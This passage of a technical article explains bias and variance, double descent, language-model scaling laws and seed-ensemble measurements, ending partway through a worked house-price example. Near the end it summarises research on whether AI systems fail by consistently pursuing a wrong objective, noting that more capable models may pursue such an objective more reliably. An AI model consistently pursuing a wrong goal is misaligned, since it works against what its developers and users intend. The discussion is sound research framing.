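Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of $p$ inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the squares of the true coefficients add up to $S$. If there are fewer examples than inputs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. Minimum-norm least squares picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, and gradient descent starting from zero converges to the same set.

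Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, keeps $p$ fixed and increases $n$. While $n$ is below $p$, the training inputs cover only $n$ of the $p$ directions in which the true coefficient vector could point. The learner can learn the part of the vector that lies in those directions and leaves the rest at zero. On average it recovers a fraction $n/p$ of the vector, so the squared bias is

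$$\left(1 - \frac np\right)^2 S.$$

Which part it recovers depends on the inputs in the training set, which adds a variance of $\frac np\left(1-\frac np\right)S$. The noise in the training labels adds a further term, which for large $n$ is the least-squares variance given earlier:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ if } n < p-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ if } n > p+1.$$

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove that these formulas are exact for any finite $n$ and $p$, and that the expected error is infinite when $n$ and $p$ differ by at most one.

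Two small cases show where the denominators come from. With one training example and $p$ inputs, noise in the outcome shifts the fitted coefficients by that noise divided by the length of the input vector. The squared length is a sum of $p$ squared normal variables, and its reciprocal has a mean of $1/(p-2)$, matching the first formula at $n = 1$. With one input and $n$ examples, the same calculation gives $1/(n-2)$, matching the second formula. With one input and one example, the fitted slope is $y/x$, and $x$ falls near zero often enough to make the mean squared error infinite.

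The table uses $p = 100$ and $S = 10\sigma^2$. All errors are in multiples of $\sigma^2$.

| Training examples | Squared bias | Variance from inputs | Variance from label noise | Excess error | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 9.1 | 89% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 42% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 1% |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
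| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% |

Below 100 examples, adding data lowers bias and raises variance, the reverse of the usual pattern. The excess error falls to about 5.4 at 68 examples, then doubles by 90. Above 100 examples, bias is zero and variance falls steadily.

Variance rises because each new example adds less new information than the last. With 90 examples, only about a tenth of a new example's squared length lies outside the directions that the earlier ones cover. The learner must still match the new outcome exactly, including its noise, so it has to change the coefficients a lot along that small remainder.

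In Nakkiran's simulations with 1,000 inputs, the average error over 50 trials closely matched the formulas. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) proves that more data can also raise the error when the inputs are not normally distributed.

If the model is also wrong, bias does come to dominate as data grows. Suppose the outcome depends on further inputs that the learner ignores, whose squared coefficients add up to $0.5\sigma^2$. In the analysis by Belkin, Hsu and Xu, these inputs act as extra label noise, which multiplies the fourth column of the table by 1.5. They also add a squared bias of $0.5\sigma^2$ that no amount of data removes. The bias share then falls from 89% with 10 examples to 3% with 110, before rising to 25% with 200, 75% with 1,000 and 97% with 10,000.

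### Measurements in neural networks

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports the measurements behind Neal's finding that bias and variance can fall together. Neal, Mittal and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 50 bootstrap samples of each data set and varied the layer's width. The result held even with only 100 training digits, but in that case bias fell steadily only if they tuned the training algorithm's step size separately for each width.

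They also assumed that shrinking a data set "can only increase variance". In the least-squares example, cutting the data from 90 examples to 50 reduces variance from 10.9 to 3.5, so the assumption is not safe for learners that fit their training data exactly.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured how bias and variance change with a network's width. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in half and trained a convolutional network on each half, repeating this three times for every width. The halves share no images, so overlap does not distort the estimate of variance. Bias fell steadily as the networks got wider, while variance first rose and then fell.

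At 25,000 examples, bias was larger than variance, so test error fell steadily, with no peak. The measured bias includes any noise in the test labels. Replacing some of the training labels with random ones made the hump in variance large enough to outweigh the fall in bias, and double descent appeared. This would explain why other researchers had seen the peak in some experiments but not in others. Deeper networks had lower bias and slightly higher variance.

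In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues varied the size of both the training set and the network. More data lowered the curve of test error against network size, but it also moved the peak towards larger networks, because fitting more examples takes a larger network. For networks near the peak, this shift could cancel or outweigh the drop in error. Some transformers trained to translate German into English did worse with 18,000 examples than with 4,000, even without added label noise. For some convolutional networks trained on images with noisy labels, four times as much data brought no improvement.

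"Deep Double Descent" expects test error to peak when the number of training examples is close to the effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error. This number depends on the length of training and the noise in the labels as well as on the number of parameters. A network can also pass through the peak during training, so that its test error falls, rises and falls again. The definition is only a rough guide, because the paper gives no principled way to decide how close to zero the training error must be or how wide the range around the peak is.

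Nakkiran and colleagues measured test error, not bias and variance, but they found that combining several networks helped a lot near the threshold, which suggests that variance caused much of the peak. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports that more data can also harm networks that learn to reproduce their inputs.

### Bias and variance depend on what one averages over

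The figures in the least-squares table are averages over both the training inputs and their labels. Some theoretical studies hold the inputs fixed and average only over the noise in the labels. The variance from the inputs then counts as bias, which raises the bias share with 50 examples from 42% to 83% without changing the learner or its total error.

Neural networks' random starting weights add another source of randomness. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, calculate every part of the error for a random-feature model as its width changes. Bias becomes infinite at the threshold if they average only over label noise, but if they average over everything random, it falls steadily with width and only the variance peaks. Nakkiran mentions theoretical work in which bias rises with more data when the model is misspecified.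 That work averaged only over label noise, so part of the rise may count as variance when the average covers everything random.

Dividing up the variance causes a similar problem. Neal and colleagues average the predictions over random starts and call the variation that remains between training sets the variance due to sampling. They call the rest the variance due to optimisation. In their experiments, the variance due to optimisation fell as networks got wider, while the variance due to sampling levelled off.

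Suppose, however, that the data and the random start each act like a coin toss, and that a prediction is too high by 1 if the coins match and too low by 1 if they differ. For any one data set, the average over starts is exactly right, so all the variance seems due to optimisation. For any one start, the average over data sets is also exactly right, so by the opposite order of averaging all the variance is due to sampling. In fact it comes from the combination. Adlam and Pennington therefore split variance into three parts,

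$$V = V_{\text{start}} + V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{both}},$$

where the last is the variance that data and start explain together beyond what each explains alone. In their model, only $V_{\text{both}}$ becomes infinite at the threshold. Averaging the predictions from $k$ random starts and $m$ independent training sets leaves

$$\frac{V_{\text{start}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{data}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{both}}}{km},$$

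so averaging over enough of either removes the peak. Label noise makes the peak larger, but it occurs without any. In plain least squares nothing is random except the data, so averaging over starts would not help there.

Random starting weights can also leave variance that more data never removes. Yang and colleagues analyse a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden units whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. With unlimited data, almost no penalty on the weights and $h$ below $d$, the squared bias is $(1-h/d)^2$ and the variance is $(h/d)(1-h/d)$, as fractions of the signal. With half as many hidden units as inputs, both are one quarter, so bias makes up only half the error even with unlimited data. Most networks train their first layer, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

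Bias also does not always fall as a model gets larger. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a simplified theory of image-generating networks in two settings. In the first, bias falls steadily as the model grows. In the second, it reaches a minimum and then rises, and even a model of unlimited size keeps a positive bias as its training set grows.

Recent authors still disagree about how much of this is settled. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes double descent as largely a matter of variance, while *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) calls it unclear which part of the test loss causes the peak. The calculations above show that variance causes it in linear and random-feature models. The evidence for trained networks is less direct but also points to variance. In an experiment with 20% label noise,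 *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* reports that individual networks showed a peak in log loss, but the average of eight did not.

### Does good tuning remove the problem?

Regularisation can remove the peak in test error. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) prove in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that, for large $n$ and $p$ and equally scaled inputs, ridge regression with the best penalty has lower error than minimum-norm least squares at every ratio of $p$ to $n$. Cross-validation finds a penalty that is just as good in the limit.

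In the example with 100 inputs, the best penalty at every sample size is ten times the sum of the squared coefficients. The standard approximation for large $p$ gives these errors, again in multiples of $\sigma^2$.

| Training examples | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Excess error without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 11 |
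| 110 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The error now falls throughout, but the variance still rises at first, peaking at 2.5 with 60 examples. This learner predicts zero when it has no data, so its variance starts at zero and has to rise before it can fall. A rise in variance therefore doesn't mean the learner is badly tuned, and it doesn't increase the error if bias falls faster.

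The best penalty is not always positive. Hastie and colleagues show that when many inputs reflect a few hidden causes, and those causes determine the outcome, an exact fit can be best in very large models. Regularisation also does not always prevent double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues still saw it in convolutional networks trained with a penalty on the weights and 20% label noise. In one case, a peak in test error remained as they varied network size, even though they stopped training at the best moment. They found no case in which more data hurt with such early stopping, but knew of no reason it could not happen.

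*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale. It suggests that regularisation, including early stopping, may be the reason.

### How should one count parameters?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that much of the puzzle of double descent comes from what researchers plot. In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues increased the number of parameters in two ways. They first added leaves to a single decision tree until it fitted the training set, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. When Curth and colleagues varied the leaves and the trees separately, neither produced a second descent. They could also move the peak or make it disappear by switching from leaves to trees at a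 different point.

A similar switch is easy to miss in minimum-norm least squares. Once there are more features than examples, the learner still fits only $n$ independent coefficients, so further features change which $n$ directions it uses but not how many. When Curth and colleagues measure flexibility by the effective number of parameters a model uses for new inputs, the double descent curves return to the familiar U shape. Their analysis covers trees, boosting and linear regression, but it does not settle whether the same holds for deep networks.

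This way of counting also helps explain what happens when $p$ stays at 100 and the data grow. With 50 examples the learner fits 50 directions, and with 90 it fits 90. More data makes it more flexible until $n$ reaches $p$, so bias falls and variance rises, as expected when a learner gains flexibility too quickly.

The peak also appears only when the learner is tested on new inputs. At the training inputs, a learner that fits every example copies the noise in each outcome, so its variance due to label noise is $\sigma^2$ for any $n$ up to $p$. Beyond that, the variance falls as $\sigma^2 p/n$, so it never rises as examples are added. With $p = 100$, it is $\sigma^2$ at 50 and 90 examples, $0.91\sigma^2$ at 110, $0.5\sigma^2$ at 200 and $0.1\sigma^2$ at 1,000. Statisticians traditionally studied error at the training inputs, which Curth and colleagues suggest is one reason double descent went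 unnoticed for so long.

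## Which dominates in language models, bias or variance?

Bias appears to make up most of a language model's error above the noise. When researchers compared several training runs of the same kind of model, the runs shared roughly 85–95% of that error. But bias's share does not grow with training data as it would in a fixed learner, because developers usually enlarge their models as they add text. Variance's share even seems to grow slightly with model size.

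A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Researchers usually score it by its average log loss per token. No model can bring this loss to zero, because most texts could continue in several ways, and that uncertainty is the noise.

### What more text leaves behind

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their losses:

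$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the estimated noise, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. If $N$ stays fixed, more text shrinks $B/D^\beta$ towards zero but doesn't change $A/N^\alpha$, much as more examples remove the variance of a fitted straight line but leave its squared bias.

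Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows what three versions of the formula give for a model of that size.

| Version | Size term, $A/N^\alpha$ | Data term, $B/D^\beta$ | Size term's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 0.083 | 0.163 | 34% |
| 2022, with unrounded exponents | 0.085 | 0.142 | 37% |
| 2024 refit | 0.081 | 0.075 | 52% |

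The 2022 figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), the source of the refit, recovered the losses of 240 of the models from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the original fit did not match the data well. The 2022 team later confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 15% at Chinchilla's size.

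According to the refit, training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text would raise the size term's share from 52% to 72%, and a hundred times as much would raise it to 85%. The share approaches 100% slowly because the data term falls only as $D^{-0.37}$. If the data term fell as $1/D$, like the variance of least squares, ten times as much text would raise the share to 92%.

More recent work suggests similar exponents but a different formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated how steeply loss falls with size and with data across 404 training runs. Both slopes shrink roughly as the power −1.3 of the quantity in question, which implies that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both about 0.3. They also found that extra text helps a large model more than a small one, whereas the 2022 formula makes the benefit the same for every size. Their replacement raises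 the sum of the two terms to a fitted power $k$:

$$L = E + \big(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\big)^k.$$

On the largest runs in their own collection, the 2022 formula's predictions of the loss were off by 5.2% on average, and the new formula's by 0.7%. On another team's collection, the errors were close, at 2.5% and 2.3%. In both formulas, the loss that remains as training text grows depends on model size.

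### Why neither term takes over

Developers rarely keep the model size $N$ fixed when they have more computation available. Training takes computation roughly proportional to $N \times D$, where $D$ is the amount of training text, so the same amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot.

Suppose a developer increases $N$ by 1% and cuts $D$ by 1%, which leaves the cost unchanged. The size term falls by about $\alpha$% and the data term rises by about $\beta$%. At the best split these changes cancel:

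$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\text{size term}}{\text{data term}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

The ratio does not depend on the budget, so the size term is the same share of the loss above the noise at every scale, $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. In the 2024 refit, that share is 51%. A kernel smoother with the best bandwidth has a constant bias share for the same reason. Videau and colleagues' formula gives the same condition for the two terms inside the brackets, because raising their sum to a power does not change which split is best.

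*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) also derives this condition and shows that the loss above the noise falls as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $C$ is the budget. With the refit's exponents, this is about $C^{-0.18}$, so halving that loss takes about 49 times as much computation.

The condition also shows why the refit matters. At Chinchilla's size, the refit's terms have a ratio of 1.08, close to the ideal 1.05. The unrounded 2022 terms have a ratio of 0.60 against an ideal of 0.84, which would mean the model was too large for its text. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the 2022 formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, in line with their other two methods. The refit is also consistent with 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the original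 practical advice to be robust.

Many developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites a practice of using 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters and two trillion tokens, the refit gives a size term of 0.36 and a data term of 0.07, so the size term makes up 84% of the excess loss. This figure is rough, because the 2022 formula is least accurate when size and data are far out of balance.

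A shortage of text would shift the balance toward variance. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%.

### Why the terms only resemble bias and variance

The size term is close to approximation error, because it remains when a model of a given size has unlimited text. Calling the data term variance is harder to justify, because each point in these fits usually comes from a single training run, which cannot show how much the predictions would vary from run to run.

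More text can reduce bias as well as variance. Developers often use each piece of text only once, so more text also means more weight updates. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes the data term as optimisation error from limited data and limited training steps. Too few updates may cause bias by leaving a model with the same mistakes in every run.

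*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the formula itself often fits much worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. Even a good fit would not show that the two terms have separate causes.

The slow decline of the data term is another sign that it isn't ordinary variance. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways loss can fall.

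Scaling is variance-limited when either model size or the amount of data stays fixed and the other grows far beyond it. For a model of fixed size and any setting of its weights, the training loss differs from the loss on the whole population by a random amount whose variance shrinks as $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of training examples. If training responds smoothly to these differences, the test loss also approaches its limit at the rate $1/D$. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this rate for several small networks of about a thousand parameters, using much larger data sets. When they instead fixed the data at about a hundred examples and widened the networks, the gap between the loss and its limit shrank in proportion to one over the width.

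Scaling with data or network size is resolution-limited when the other is effectively unlimited. A very large network can fit its training data exactly and still be wrong between the examples. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface with $r$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest of $D$ training examples shrinks as $D^{-1/r}$. With a smooth target and no noise, the error from those gaps can fall as $D^{-4/r}$. Networks trained to imitate other networks followed this rule closely, but the pattern was less clear for standard image datasets. This error resembles the kernel smoother's bias, which comes from using examples that are too far away.

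A model can show both kinds of scaling at once. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), the scarcer resource has the slow, resolution-limited exponent, and the more plentiful one has an exponent of 1. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the resolution-limited case better describes current progress, because developers keep increasing both size and data. The fitted exponents of about 0.3 are consistent with this.

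The classical argument about bias therefore applies to a language model only when the training text is very plentiful relative to the model's size. The 2022 formula is probably wrong in that case, because it makes the last part of the error fall as $D^{-\beta}$ instead of $1/D$. The formula Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 does approach its limit as $1/D$ when the model size is fixed.

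### Rare patterns

Text contains a few very common patterns and a huge number of rare ones, which may explain why more data reduces error so slowly. Suppose the $i$th most common pattern has frequency proportional to $i^{-s}$, with $s$ greater than 1. Suppose also that a learner predicts a pattern correctly once the pattern has appeared in its training data, and incorrectly until then.

After $n$ examples, the learner has probably seen the patterns whose frequency is above $1/n$. These are roughly the $n^{1/s}$ most common ones. All the rarer patterns together account for a share of the text proportional to

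$$n^{-(1 - 1/s)}.$$

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, credit this kind of law to Marcus Hutter. With $s = 1.5$, the error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, which is close to the data exponents fitted to language models. Each pattern stops causing errors soon after the learner first sees it, but there are always rarer patterns it has not seen.

Most of this error is bias. If a pattern has frequency $p$, the chance that $n$ examples all miss it is about $q = e^{-np}$. On that pattern, the learner's squared bias is $q^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$. But $q^2$ equals $e^{-2np}$, the chance that twice as many examples would miss the pattern. The total squared bias after $n$ examples is therefore equal to the total error after $2n$, and the bias share is

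$$2^{-(1-1/s)},$$

or 79% when $s = 1.5$. It does not change with the amount of data. So even a learner with unlimited memory can have a data term that consists mostly of bias. If its memory held only the $K$ most common patterns, it would also have an error proportional to $K^{-(s-1)}$ that no amount of text could remove, and this would play the part of the size term.

The patterns in this calculation cannot simply be single words. Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of about 0.94 for word frequencies in two collections of English text, and with an exponent below 1, the result depends on vocabulary size.

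### A width limit that more text cannot remove

Enoch and Dohmatob analyse a small language model that predicts each word from the one before it. The model represents every word by a list of $w$ random numbers and learns to turn that list into a prediction. If the text contains more than $w$ distinct words, the model can't treat every word separately.

Let $S$ be the number of distinct words in the training text and $n$ the number of word pairs. Let $c$ be the chance that two independent continuations of the same word are identical. The model's expected excess squared error, compared with an unrestricted word-pair model, is about

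$$\underbrace{c\,w\,\nu}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(1-c)\,\frac{S-w}{n}}_{\text{variance}}, \qquad\text{where } \nu \text{ solves}\quad w = \sum_i \frac{\hat p_i}{\hat p_i+\nu}$$

and $\hat p_i$ is the observed frequency of word $i$. More text makes the variance vanish but not the bias.

The formula becomes simple if all $M$ words in the language are equally common and appear in the text. The bias is then $c(1-w/M)$, and its share of the excess error is

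$$\frac{cn}{cn + (1-c)M},$$

whatever the width. With 10,000 words and $c = 0.1$, the bias share is 53% after 100,000 word pairs, 92% after a million and 99% after ten million. This is the classical prediction in a model of language, and it holds because the width stays fixed.

The limit matters less when word frequencies are unequal. If all words were equally common, a width of half the vocabulary would prevent half of the achievable improvement. With 50,000 words and an exponent of 0.94, it would prevent only about 14%, because the best fit uses most of its capacity for common words.

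Enoch and Dohmatob measure the excess error against the best fit to the same training text. Their variance term therefore omits the error that even the unrestricted model would make on new text because its counts come from a limited sample.

### Training the same model from different seeds

Researchers have to train a model more than once to measure its variance directly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. They used three public families of models and a fourth they trained themselves, whose models have 0.9 million to 170 million parameters and predict text one character at a time.

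They averaged the log-probabilities of the models in each group, as in the decomposition of log loss. The combined prediction's improvement over the models' average loss measures their disagreement, which is variance. The remaining loss above the noise is error that the models share.

Both parts fell as powers of the number of parameters, but disagreement fell more slowly in every family.

| Family | Exponent for disagreement | Exponent for shared error |
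|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 text | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma text | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Character models | 0.082 | 0.170 |

The Qwen pairs combine two generations of a model, so they differ in more than their seeds. The figures also depend on which model sizes are included in the fit. Adding two smaller Pythia sizes lowers Pythia's exponent for disagreement from 0.200 to 0.138.

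Pythia is a useful case because all its models were trained on the same amount of text. From 14 million to 405 million parameters, disagreement fell by 37% and shared error by about 58%, so variance's share of the excess loss rose from 8% to 12%.

These shares depend on the noise, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 per byte of text (a byte is roughly one character), with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss any model they tested achieved on the same text. The table shows variance's share for the smallest and largest Delphi models under different assumptions.

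| Assumed noise per byte | 447 million parameters | 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

Variance's share of the error rises with model size at every noise level in the estimated range, though only slightly at the low end, and it falls if the noise is zero. The trend would reverse in any of the public families only if the noise were below about 0.2. That seems unlikely, although the low end of the range relies on the same kind of power law that the study tests. The conclusion that most of the error is shared is safer, because less noise would make the shared part even larger.

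If the fitted laws continued to a trillion parameters, bias would still be the larger part of the excess loss, and variance would make up between 13% and 33%, depending on the family.

In the character models, disagreement changed little once training had passed 25 bytes of text per parameter. Any further improvement must therefore have come from the shared error, so variance's share rose as the data grew, which is the opposite of what the classical argument predicts. However, these models are very small, and the public families lacked suitable intermediate versions for the same test. Random starting weights may partly explain the rise, since they can leave variance that more data never removes, as in Yang and colleagues' analysis of a network with a random first layer.

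Two further results suggest where the disagreement comes from. Character models that shared the first half of their training and then saw the remaining text in different orders disagreed about 63% less than usual, so much of the disagreement seems to arise early. In Pythia, disagreement fell quickly with model size on easily predicted tokens and slowly on difficult ones.

The models in a seed group all learned from the same collection of text, though, so any peculiarity of that collection affects them all and counts as shared error. In Adlam and Pennington's terms, the measurement includes $V_{\text{start}}$ and $V_{\text{both}}$ but leaves out $V_{\text{data}}$. The full variance must be at least as large as these figures, but nobody has retrained large models on enough separate collections to measure how much larger it is.

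### When text is scarce

Kim and colleagues studied training with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of web text. The usual approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the model. With ordinary settings, this soon failed, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The problem was too little regularisation. The largest models needed a weight penalty about 30 times the standard strength. With that change, loss fell steadily as the models grew. Kim and colleagues then extended the curves to estimate the lowest loss each approach could reach.

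| Approach | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One model, ordinary regularisation | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model, strong regularisation | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| Ever more models, each ever larger | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Enlarging a model therefore does not remove all the variance from its random seed.

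The difference between 3.43 and 3.17 gives a rough idea of that variance. Kim and colleagues' curves give a noise estimate of 1.89 to 1.96, so the difference is about 17% of the single model's excess loss. This estimate is inexact because the models in the ensemble were trained with weaker regularisation and more passes over the text. They fitted their training text more closely, which suits an ensemble because averaging removes some of the resulting variance. Most of the excess loss would remain even with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, and only more text would reduce it.

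Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens for three approaches: one model with ordinary settings, one with strong regularisation, and an ensemble of ever-larger models. The excess loss fell at nearly the same rate for all three, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. If that continues, the gain from ensembles will stay a constant fraction of the excess loss, and variance will not shrink relative to bias. However, each curve is fitted to results from only four amounts of text, and for two of the approaches every point is itself an extrapolation.

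Ensembles have less of an advantage when text is plentiful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared small ensembles with single models that had the same total number of parameters or used the same training compute. Most ensembles had a higher loss, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Their fitted laws predict that ensembles will eventually have the lower loss, because disagreement between an ensemble's members shrinks more slowly than the benefit of enlarging a single model.

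### Asking one model the same question many times

*The Hot Mess of AI* uses bias and variance in a different sense. The researchers asked one finished model the same question at least 30 times, without retraining it, and measured how much its answers varied. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its predicted probability, so the answers can differ even though the weights do not. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

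Variance of this kind need not shrink as training data grows. A model could learn from unlimited text and still answer a hard question differently each time. This method also misses variance between training runs. If one run produced a model that always gave the same wrong answer, and another produced a model that was always right, the method would find only bias in the first model.

The study examines whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. Its main measure is variance divided by total error, which equals one minus the bias share if there is no noise. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

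Longer reasoning often goes with harder questions, and difficulty alone could explain why variance makes up a larger share of the error when models reason longer. The researchers therefore also compared different attempts at the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in attempts with more reasoning than usual, although their accuracy was similar.

The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, which they grouped by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on harder questions. Variance's share of the error therefore fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the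 trend for the hardest questions as noisy.

In a simpler test, researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias and variance both fell as the models grew, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as its answers become more consistent. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while variance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, variance's share rises from 33% to 50%. The measure also assumes that there is no noise, so a mistake in the answer key counts as bias.

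As expected, averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini made variance fall in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. According to the paper, averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because many actions can't be undone and tried again.

They also say they would expect bias to dominate when the training objective is wrong. Their own tasks all had a clear correct result, so there was little difference between what the developers wanted and what the models had learned to aim for. With a wrong objective, a more capable model may follow it more accurately and consistently. Variance would then shrink as the model failed less often to meet the objective, but the error in the objective would remain as bias.

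## How should data size guide the choice of learner?

A large data set is a reason to try flexible learners, but there is no fixed number of examples at which to switch. According to the crossover formula, the number depends on how much variance the flexible learner adds and how much bias it removes. Developers can estimate both, at least roughly, from data they already have.

### A procedure

1. Set aside test examples that resemble the cases the predictor will meet in use.
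2. Train each learner on subsets of increasing size, for example doubling each time.
3. Compare training error with test error at each size.
4. Train on several separate subsets of the same size and measure how much the predictions differ.
5. Fit a curve to the test errors and extend it to larger sizes.
6. Decide whether to buy data, add flexibility or average several models.

The second step includes retuning each learner at every size, as Viering and Loog (2021) recommend in *The Shape of Learning Curves*.

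For squared error, the fourth step gives an estimate of the variance, which is half the mean squared difference between the predictions of two predictors trained on independent sets. With too little data for separate subsets, developers can repeat cross-validation with new random splits, as in *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications*. They need more than one round because each round predicts each example only once. However, the training sets overlap, so this method underestimates the variance.

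### Two learners and 8,000 sales

Suppose the estate agent now has 8,000 past sales to train on and a separate test set. The table gives invented squared errors as a percentage of the price variance.

| Training examples | Simple: training error | Simple: test error | Flexible: training error | Flexible: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 26.0 |
| 2,000 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 2.8 | 22.7 |
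| 4,000 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 20.3 |
| 8,000 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 4.8 | 18.6 |

The simple learner's training and test errors are converging on about 16, so training it on more sales would lower its test error by only about 0.3. The flexible learner's wide gap between training and test error suggests high variance but doesn't measure it.

To measure variance, the agent divides the 8,000 sales into four sets of 2,000 and trains both learners on each. Suppose the mean squared difference between runs is 2 for the simple learner and 16 for the flexible one. The variances are half of these, 1 and 8. Subtracting them from the test errors at 2,000 examples leaves 16.0 and 14.7, which are noise plus squared bias. The noise is the same for both learners and can't exceed 14.7, so at least 1.3 of the simple learner's error is squared bias.

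To see when the flexible learner might overtake, the agent fits the curve

$$\text{test error} = c + a\left(\frac{n}{1{,}000}\right)^{-b},$$

where $c$ is the level at which the error stops falling. Three quite different curves all pass within 0.3 of every measured value.

| Limit $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | Error at 16,000 | Error at 64,000 | Overtakes the simple learner at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.30 | 16.9 | 14.5 | 24,000 |
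| 14 | 12.0 | 0.46 | 17.4 | 15.8 | 47,000 |
| 16 | 10.25 | 0.65 | 17.7 | 16.7 | never |

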